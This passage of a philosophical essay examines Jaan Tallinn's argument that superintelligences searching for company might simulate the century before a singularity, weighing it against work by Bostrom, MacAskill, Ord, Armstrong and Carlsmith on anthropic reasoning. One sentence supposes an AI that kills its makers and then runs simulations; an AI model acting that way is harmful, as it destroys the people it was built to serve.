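The surprise returns if humans survive and spread, because Tallinn's "people in the past, present, and future" would then include trillions of later people. It also returns if machine minds count. In both cases, Fred's position is typical only if simulations of our century outnumber the experiences of that later era. Tallinn compared these simulations only with simulations of other periods of history, which are much easier to outnumber.

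He might answer that a superintelligence could never mistake itself for Fred, but neither could a medieval farmer, and Tallinn counted the farmers. He might instead suppose that superintelligences have no experiences, which is possible even if some programs do. Humans would then be the whole class again, and the puzzle would depend entirely on how many humans are still to come.

### Infinite lanes

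Tallinn pointed out a weakness in his argument. If the multiverse is infinite, each lane of the highway may contain infinitely many pictures. You can then pair the pictures in one lane with those in the next, one by one, without running out of either, and conclude that no lane is more crowded than another.

He replied that we do not experience winning the lottery as often as losing it. So either the multiverse is finite, or frequency matters even in an infinite one. Bostrom makes a similar argument about science. Suppose the background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, infinitely many astronomers with faulty instruments will still measure 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is evidence about the real temperature only because such readings are more frequent when the temperature is 2.7.

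The reply succeeds against anyone who treats all lanes as equal, since that person could learn nothing from any measurement. But it does not provide a way to compare the lanes that Tallinn cared about. For lottery tickets, the natural way is to count the winners and losers inside a sphere in space as the sphere grows. If one ticket in a million wins, the share of winners settles at one in a million. This method fails for separate universes, some containing physical twenty-first centuries and others simulated ones, because the distance between them is undefined and no sphere can include more than one.

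Without a natural method of counting, the order can change the result. In the usual list of whole numbers, half are even. If we instead list two odd numbers, then one even number, then the next two odd numbers, and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the list is even. Cosmologists call their version of this difficulty the measure problem and have no agreed solution. Tallinn's lottery reply shows that some way of counting must be right, but he needed one that puts a crowd in Fred's lane.

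### Identical copies

The sleeper story causes a second problem, because the highway argument requires the number of copies to matter. Fred's day felt the same with two copies as it would have with one, and Tallinn used this to argue that a person is in all the places where his copies are. But if a thousand identical Freds share one experience, adding another thousand does not make his lane more crowded.

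Bostrom calls the two views Duplication and Unification. Under Duplication, two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though nobody could tell the experiences apart from the inside, while under Unification they have only one. He argues for Duplication, partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and in an infinite universe where every brain state already exists somewhere, nobody could cause any pain.

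He also argues that in an infinite universe, Unification leaves exactly one of each possible experience, so false readings of 3.1 degrees would be as common as true readings of 2.7. Tallinn's lottery reply would then fail too, because every way of winning and every way of losing would occur just once. So Tallinn needed Duplication to answer the infinity objection, even without simulations.

Bostrom also describes an odd consequence of Unification. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred in a distant galaxy. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff accepted Unification anyway. He imagined two identical brains on an operating table, with surgeons swapping their matter piece by piece until each brain lay where the other had been. You never seem to cross the table, so he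 concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there may be two experiences throughout, whatever we say about who moved.

Tallinn can repair his argument by giving up part of the sleeper story. Fred noticed nothing because neither copy could observe the other, which is compatible with two separate experiences. But if the experiences are separate, it makes sense for Fred to ask which room he is in, and for us to ask which universe we are in. Tallinn needed the question about universes to make sense anyway, since he went on to say that we should bet on living in a simulation.

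Slightly different simulations would avoid the problem of exact copies, because each would contain some new experiences even under Unification. This helps only if the multiverse is too small to contain those experiences already, but Tallinn wanted a multiverse large enough to repeat everything.

### Perhaps our time only seems special

Someone who feels Fred's surprise can also conclude that the television professor was wrong. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) argues for doubting claims like the professor's. He examines Derek Parfit's view that we live at the most important time in history, which he interprets as a claim about how much good a person can do with a given amount of resources.

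MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If humans settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each star as on Earth, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The prior probability that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

MacAskill accepts that improbable things happen. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", meaning that a reasonably plausible alternative would have made it likely. Salamon's lottery relies on the same reasoning, but Tallinn thought we might be wrong about the universe, whereas MacAskill thinks we have probably reasoned badly about our own importance.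 People notice the events around them more than those of other centuries, and those who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. Claims that the present is uniquely important are also old. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), an earlier version of the argument, also addresses Tallinn's explanation. MacAskill agreed that someone who seems to live at the most influential time is much more likely than others to be in a simulation, because our descendants would probably study such a time more than any other. But he treated being in a simulation as one example of "something funny going on" and was reluctant to prefer it to the more mundane possibility that the arguments for our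 importance are weak.

That order is reasonable, because we should check that we really are in such an unlikely position before revising our picture of the world to explain it. But MacAskill also sets a very high standard for evidence. He calculates that moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million to a probability of 1 in 10 would take evidence that favours the claim by about 10 million to one. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides about three to one. In 2020 the case for a coming singularity rested mostly on informal arguments, though the use of AI to build new AI has since given it firmer support.

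Mogensen noticed that MacAskill does not hold all claims to this standard. MacAskill believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, mainly because we know more. At least 100 billion people have lived before us, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill evidently thinks that comparing today's science and morals with those of 1600 is enough to overcome this low prior.

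### Someone has to live early

MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion is so small mostly because we live so early. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. For someone that early, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, provided those million all live early. Multiplying the two chances gives MacAskill's figure. So even if he is right that we exaggerate our influence, most of the coincidence remains, because nobody disputes that we live before any settlement of the galaxy.

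Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made a related objection in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. Extinction, or a permanent takeover by one set of values, can happen only once, so its prior should be higher for early centuries than for late ones. Ord used Laplace's rule that if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives about 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord preferred to measure time in human lives and estimated that a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to about 5%. A variant of the rule gives 2.5%. Ordinary evidence could easily raise either number above 10%.

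MacAskill replied that the same rule would make the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives them chances of being the most influential that add up to only three quarters, although one of them must be. The answer also depends on whether the count begins with our species, with farming or with computers. Ord said he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones or the number of future people is highly uncertain, and not for strength when the total population is known.

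A singularity fits Ord's description better than MacAskill's, since the wait for it would end once it arrived. But Ord was estimating the chance that the event happens this century, while Fred wants to know why he is one of the people who live through it. If a vast population comes afterwards, a 5% chance of the event doesn't make Fred's position any less unusual.

Mogensen questions whether we should assume the vast population. MacAskill builds it into the claim he is testing, but people who call our time pivotal usually do so because they think humanity may be about to die out. Someone unsure how many people are to come should set their prior by averaging the chances under each possible total, and small totals contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, you have at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential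 people from now on, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

A short future would also explain why we seem to be early. Suppose you think it equally likely that one trillion or a thousand trillion humans will ever live. A randomly chosen human has a one in ten chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is smaller, and a one in ten thousand chance if it is larger. Finding yourself among them makes the smaller total a thousand times more likely than the larger. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument, which uses the same premises about random draws as Tallinn's argument. MacAskill avoids it by adding an assumption that favours worlds with more observers.

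One can also deny that there is a puzzle. Any civilisation with a long future has a first 100 billion members, and all of them could correctly say that a random draw would almost never have picked them. They would still be right to believe that they live early, just as card players are right to believe they were dealt an ordinary hand, even though any particular hand is improbable. Fred can reason the same way unless another explanation is plausible enough to make his position suspicious. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that anthropic reasoning and simulation arguments both cast doubt on the belief that we live very early in a civilisation that will one day fill the accessible universe. Fred can reasonably stop worrying about the odds if he thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would simulate people like him. Tallinn thought it quite likely, and he had a particular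 reason in mind why a superintelligence would do it.

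## Why superintelligences might simulate our century

Tallinn introduces his reason over lunch. Fred stops at a restaurant whose staff like philosophy, and the waiter gives him a menu with three options and tells him that he has to accept at least one. The menu is a joke about the simulation argument, which Bostrom set out in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argued that at least one of these statements is true:

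- Almost no civilisation at our level reaches the stage where it could run detailed simulations of its ancestors.
- Almost no civilisation that reaches this stage runs many of them.
- We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The argument depends mostly on how many simulated histories there are for every real one. This number is the fraction of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, times the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, times the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. If one civilisation in a thousand reaches that stage, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. About 99.9% of people with experiences like ours would then live in simulations.

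A billion is a cautious figure by Bostrom's estimates. He calculated that simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² per second. Such a computer could simulate all those minds in one second with a millionth of its power.

The last step is what Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If 99.9% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing in your experience indicates whether you are one of them, you should be 99.9% confident that you are. He compares this to carrying a DNA sequence that has no visible effects. If 30% of the population carries it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it.

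In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three options. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation option a "substantial probability" but no number. He notes that people often find one of the options obvious but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

Tallinn did choose between the options. He thought the extinction option "unlikely, not to mention overly pessimistic", because it would require practically every civilisation in a multiverse to die out. Pessimism is not evidence against a claim, but Tallinn could have given a better reason. The disaster he feared most would not stop the simulations, because an AI that killed its makers could still run them. His double-digit estimate for death by AGI therefore does not support the extinction option, which depends on disasters that strike before anyone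 builds a superintelligence.

Tallinn also found it hard to believe that our descendants, biological or artificial, would all lose interest in history. He said that scientists were simulating the universe more and more, and that a superintelligence might have to run simulations to predict and plan. The trend is weak evidence, since the simulations he mentioned model the cosmos, not human minds. Planning is a better reason, though a planner can often use statistics instead, as a traffic engineer predicts a jam without modelling any driver's thoughts. Bostrom suggested that advanced civilisations might ban such simulations because of the suffering in them, or might have nothing left to learn from them. Tallinn needed a motive that would still apply in those cases, and he proposed loneliness.

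### Conversation without signals

A superintelligence that thinks very fast would find light very slow. A reply from another star would take years, and no signal could reach the more distant parts of the multiverse. Travelling in search of company would waste a lot of energy.

Tallinn's solution relies on his premise that every physical process is a computation. If another superintelligence is a computation, you can run the same computation yourself and talk to it. If the other superintelligence is also running an accurate copy of you, he argued, the situation could be indistinguishable from a conversation between the originals. One viewer of the talk suspected he meant acausal trade, in which two agents who cannot exchange signals each do something the other wants because each can predict what the other will do.

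Tallinn did not discuss one difficulty with this idea. An accurate copy of your partner must include your partner's copy of you, which includes your copy of your partner, and so on without end. A finite computer could simulate only a simplified partner, unless each side can work out what its partner would say without simulating the other in full.

The superintelligence also has to decide whom to simulate. Tallinn suggested that it could search "mind space" by simulating many physically possible superintelligences and keeping the most interesting and useful ones. A program could generate strange minds at random, but most of them would probably exist nowhere else. To find minds that other parts of the multiverse produce, the superintelligence has to simulate how such minds arise, including the civilisations that build them, which is why it might simulate our century.

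### The simulation tree

Many of these histories would begin the same way. Two possible superintelligences might have the same past up to the year when one laboratory rather than another made the decisive discovery. A searcher with limited computing power would compute that shared past only once. Tallinn compared this method, which programmers call tree search, to making a film, then erasing the last frame and drawing it slightly differently, then erasing and redrawing the last two.

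Suppose history has eleven steps, at levels 0 to 10, and each step can continue in two ways. Level 0 then contains one step, level 1 contains two, level 2 contains four, and level 10 contains 1,024, each ending in a different superintelligence. Running all 1,024 histories separately would take 11,264 steps, but running them as a tree takes only 2,047 because the steps they share are run once.

Half of those 2,047 steps are in level 10, and only about 3% are in levels 0 to 5. If each step contains the same number of people, a person picked at random from the tree will probably live close to a singularity. In his abstract for *Singularity Saturday, with Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, Tallinn described the result as a universe in which, for a human observer, the singularity is "the norm, not the exception".

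However, Level 10 has 1,024 steps whether the searcher runs a tree or separate histories, so the tree adds no people at the end. All the saving comes from the earlier levels, so the last lane of Tallinn's highway looks crowded because he has removed most of the cars from the other lanes.

### Why are we not closer?

The viewer who suspected acausal trade also pointed out that the tree seems to place simulated people too close to the singularity. If their number grows exponentially until then, most of them should live a fraction of a second before it, but Tallinn's audience thought it was decades away.

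Whether this objection succeeds depends on how long a step lasts. With two branches per step, about half the people live before the last step, about a quarter before the last two steps, and so on. The table applies this to people who live at least 20 years before the singularity, in a tree with enough levels.

| Length of one step | Share of simulated people living at least 20 years before the singularity |
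|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 in 2 |
| 10 years | 1 in 4 |
| 5 years | 1 in 16 |
| 1 year | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 month | about 1 in 10⁷² |

Fred's position is unremarkable if each step is ten years, but with monthly steps it is less likely than the lottery win that Salamon said should make you doubt the rules. In that case, the tree replaces one incredible coincidence with another. Short steps would still be a problem even if the singularity arrived tomorrow, because the people who heard the talk in 2012 would have been 14 years early, and with yearly steps only about one simulated person in 16,000 lives that long before the singularity.

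Tallinn did not say how long a step lasts, and his film comparison suggests it is very short. But a searcher who wants different minds has little reason to branch in the last second, when almost nothing can change what the machine will be like. It would do better to branch at events that affect who builds the machine and how, which may be years apart. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a guess about the searcher's methods.

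The same viewer asked how much computing power a superintelligence would use to simulate people like us. It wants to talk to other superintelligences, so it might use most of its computing power to simulate them after their singularities. If those minds count as observers, simulated humans are rare again and the original puzzle returns. One reply was that origins matter if you want to know what kinds of superintelligence you might meet. That is a reason to simulate our century, but not to use more computing power on it than on the conversation afterwards. Tallinn's best answer is that a searching superintelligence rejects most candidates. Even if it talks to only one of the 1,024, it still has to simulate all of their histories.

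The computing power required could also end the search before it finds anyone. Bostrom noted that even one advanced civilisation might take too much to simulate, in which case we should expect simulators to stop a run just before its people become advanced. Tallinn's searcher cannot stop early, because it needs the superintelligence that emerges at the end.

### Armstrong's five worlds

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether our place in history is evidence that we live in such a tree. He used the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule of weighting each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. Let N be the number of observers whose experiences you cannot distinguish from your own, and let X be anything else you are unsure about. If P is the probability before you take your own existence into account, then

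P_SIA(N = n and X = x) = n × P(N = n and X = x) / E(N)

where E(N), the expected value of N, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Once you know how many people are in your position, SIA doesn't change what you should expect about the future. People often take it to mean that we should expect large populations in general, but Armstrong showed with a small example why this is wrong. A population starts at 3 and changes twice, once between the past and the present and once between the present and the future. Each time it is equally likely to fall by one, stay the same or grow by one, so there are nine possible histories, each with a probability of 1/9. SIA weights them by the present population, so each history with 4 people alive now rises to 4/27, each with 3 stays at 3/27, and each with 2 falls to 2/27. If you then count the people alive now and find 4, the future population is equally likely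 to be 3, 4 or 5, just as it would be without SIA.

This matters because Tallinn's tree answers a different question from Fred's. If you know only that you are somewhere in the tree, you should expect to be near the end. But Fred already knows what stage his civilisation has reached and wants to know whether it is the last.

Armstrong compared five possible worlds. The one Tallinn described has eight civilisations at our stage. The figures below fill in Armstrong's comparison under the assumption that each step has two branches and that three stages came before ours. The last column applies the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the random-draw rule behind Tallinn's highway, and counts everyone in the simulations.

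| World | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations at all stages | Chance that a random member is at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: a tree that ends just after our stage | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| W2: the same tree with one more stage before the singularity | 8 | 31 | 26% |
| W3: shaped like W2, with the same total as W1 | about 4 | 15 | 26% |
| W4: separate histories, with as many at our stage as W1 | 8 | 32 | 25% |
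| W5: separate histories, with the same total as W1 | about 4 | 15 | 25% |

SIA depends only on the number of civilisations at our stage. It roughly halves the odds of W3 and W5 against W1, but leaves the odds of W2 and W4 against W1 unchanged. So SIA gives us no reason to think that we live in a tree rather than in separate histories, or that the singularity is the next stage rather than the one after.

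Armstrong concluded that anyone who prefers W1 must do so because of a prior, a judgement about how likely each world was to begin with. One suitable prior treats large total populations as less likely than small ones, which counts against W2 and W4. This prior is not enough, because SIA would strongly favour a world where superintelligences simulate only the people closest to a singularity and use statistics for earlier history. It would favour even more strongly a world where one superintelligence simulates only you, over and over, and that world would outweigh all the others unless its prior were very low.

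Tallinn's own rule, SSA, is more favorable to the tree, because it makes our position about twice as likely in W1 as in any of the other worlds. But a factor of two is weak support for such an unusual theory, and it disappears if the reference class includes the superintelligences that come afterwards. Philosophers also disagree about which rule is right. Carlsmith prefers SIA, but he thinks accepting it means becoming certain that the universe is infinite and then not knowing how to reason about which infinite universe we are in.

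Tallinn's claim holds only conditionally. If superintelligences run trees like this, with steps of about a decade, and if simulated humans outnumber everyone else in the reference class, then living shortly before a singularity is ordinary. That answers Fred's question about luck, but Fred would need other evidence that the trees exist.

### From counting to belief

Carlsmith raises two objections to Bostrom's inference from the number of simulated people to the belief that we are among them. First, the argument relies on what we have learned about physics and computers, but if we live in a simulation, our evidence may describe only the simulated world, not the world containing the computer that runs it. Second, the argument is selective, because it relies on our evidence about computing power while setting aside other ordinary beliefs, some of which would imply that we are not simulated.

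Bostrom answers that the argument holds either way. If we live in a simulation, the simulation option is true, and if we do not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original reasoning applies. At least one of the three options must therefore still be true, but this reply does not make the simulation option more probable, because the second case assumes we are not in a simulation.

Carlsmith thinks a better version of the argument doesn't need claims about computing power. In one thought experiment, you wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. You read on a sign that God created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them in identical rooms, and gave each a random number from 1 to 10. If you believe the sign, you should be 90% confident that you are simulated, because the 3 is equally likely either way. Carlsmith argues that the details of our lives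 are like the 3, so anyone who believes that most people with experiences like ours live in simulations should believe that they do too.

But Carlsmith's version only rules out believing both that such simulations vastly outnumber real lives and that we are probably real. We can still doubt the evidence for many simulations and conclude that there are few. The case for many therefore depends on Tallinn's idea that superintelligences would run simulations to communicate, which is a guess about what minds far beyond ours would want.

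His story also goes beyond the case that Bostrom considers most secure. Bostrom wrote mainly about civilisations that simulate their own ancestors. A superintelligence looking for strangers would simulate many species, and Bostrom is unsure whether we can apply indifference to observers very different from ourselves. Carlsmith is more willing to do so. He argues that a human should not feel safe even in a world where most people who seem to live early in history are simulated squid-people. If he is right, the conclusion still applies to Fred, even though the search in Tallinn's story involves many kinds of minds.

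Fred might think he has an extra reason to believe he is in a simulation, because he is a programmer who may decide the fate of the universe. Bostrom considers a similar idea in a question about Elon Musk. Simulators might find important people more interesting and run simulations in which only those people are fully conscious. But this adds little to the general argument. Suppose Fred and his unremarkable neighbour both think there is a 60% chance that hardly any simulations exist. If the general argument works, both should already assign nearly all of the remaining 40% to living in a simulation, and a million extra simulations of Fred would barely raise his probability of being in one.

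### Living as if it were real

Tallinn told his audience that believing all this was "not a license to go crazy", and he gave two reasons to carry on as if the world were physical. The first was that our actions determine the result of the simulation, and nobody would run it without caring about the result, so we can influence the simulators' world. The second, from former Singularity Institute president Michael Vassar, was that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if he knows that most people who think so are in mental institutions, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right. Tallinn added that some of our copies live in the physical universe and that, in a deterministic world, they do whatever we do.

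Vassar's reason is stronger. If only one in a thousand of your copies is physical, but that copy can affect a future a million times larger than anything inside a simulation, its effects should dominate your decision. Influence over the simulators is harder to use, because we do not know what they want or whether we should want it too.

The tree makes Vassar's reason more important. Once the searcher has seen which superintelligence a branch produces, it erases that ending and backs up to try another. Most simulated people would then have no future beyond their singularity, and only the physical copies would live with the long-term results of their actions.

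Bostrom gives similar advice, recommending "brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to other people and animals", though he thinks the possibility that we are simulated may matter to how we create superintelligence. He also discusses a warning from the philosopher Preston Greene that a physics experiment proving we are simulated could lead the simulators to shut us down, because our history would no longer resemble a real one. Talks like Tallinn's do not carry this risk, since people in unsimulated civilisations would make the same arguments.

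### From Vinge's praise to the 2026 version

Vinge spoke later the same day. In Vinge (2012), *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, he calls the situations that Tallinn and Hanson explored "seriously strange" and says probably no human had discussed them before 1970. He says people will meet more and more ideas that "come close to being something new under the sun", and offers the two talks as examples. The notice for the London event overstated this, reporting that he had described the talks as refuting the saying that there is nothing new under the sun. He does not say whether he thinks Tallinn is right.

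A less friendly viewer said that Tallinn had spent his talk arguing for deism, the belief in a creator who made the world and then left it alone, and invited others to find the mistake. The comparison is partly fair, since the world Tallinn describes does have creators. Bostrom once explained the simulation argument to a lifelong atheist, who called it the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard and immediately became an agnostic. But Bostrom stresses that simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own universe and possibly mortal. Tallinn's simulators also differ from a deist creator because they keep rewinding the world to change it. Calling the argument deism also doesn't show which of its steps is wrong.

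Tallinn ended the talk by calling everything in it "just a hypothesis", and he expected more convincing ones to follow. When a listener asked about it on Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, in an episode TuneIn dates to 21 May 2026, he called it "the most fun presentation that I've ever given". He again argued that mature civilisations run by AIs are too far apart to exchange signals, so they try to communicate by simulating one another. To do that they have to model how such civilisations arise, which he said makes the twenty-first century a "very attractive place to simulate".

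He did not mention the tree, so the argument no longer depends on the length of a step, and nobody has to explain why we are years from the singularity instead of a fraction of a second. This shorter version is closer to the scenario Armstrong mentioned, in which superintelligences simulate only the people near a singularity. SIA would strongly favour that scenario, but only for someone who already found it plausible that superintelligences want to talk to each other this way.
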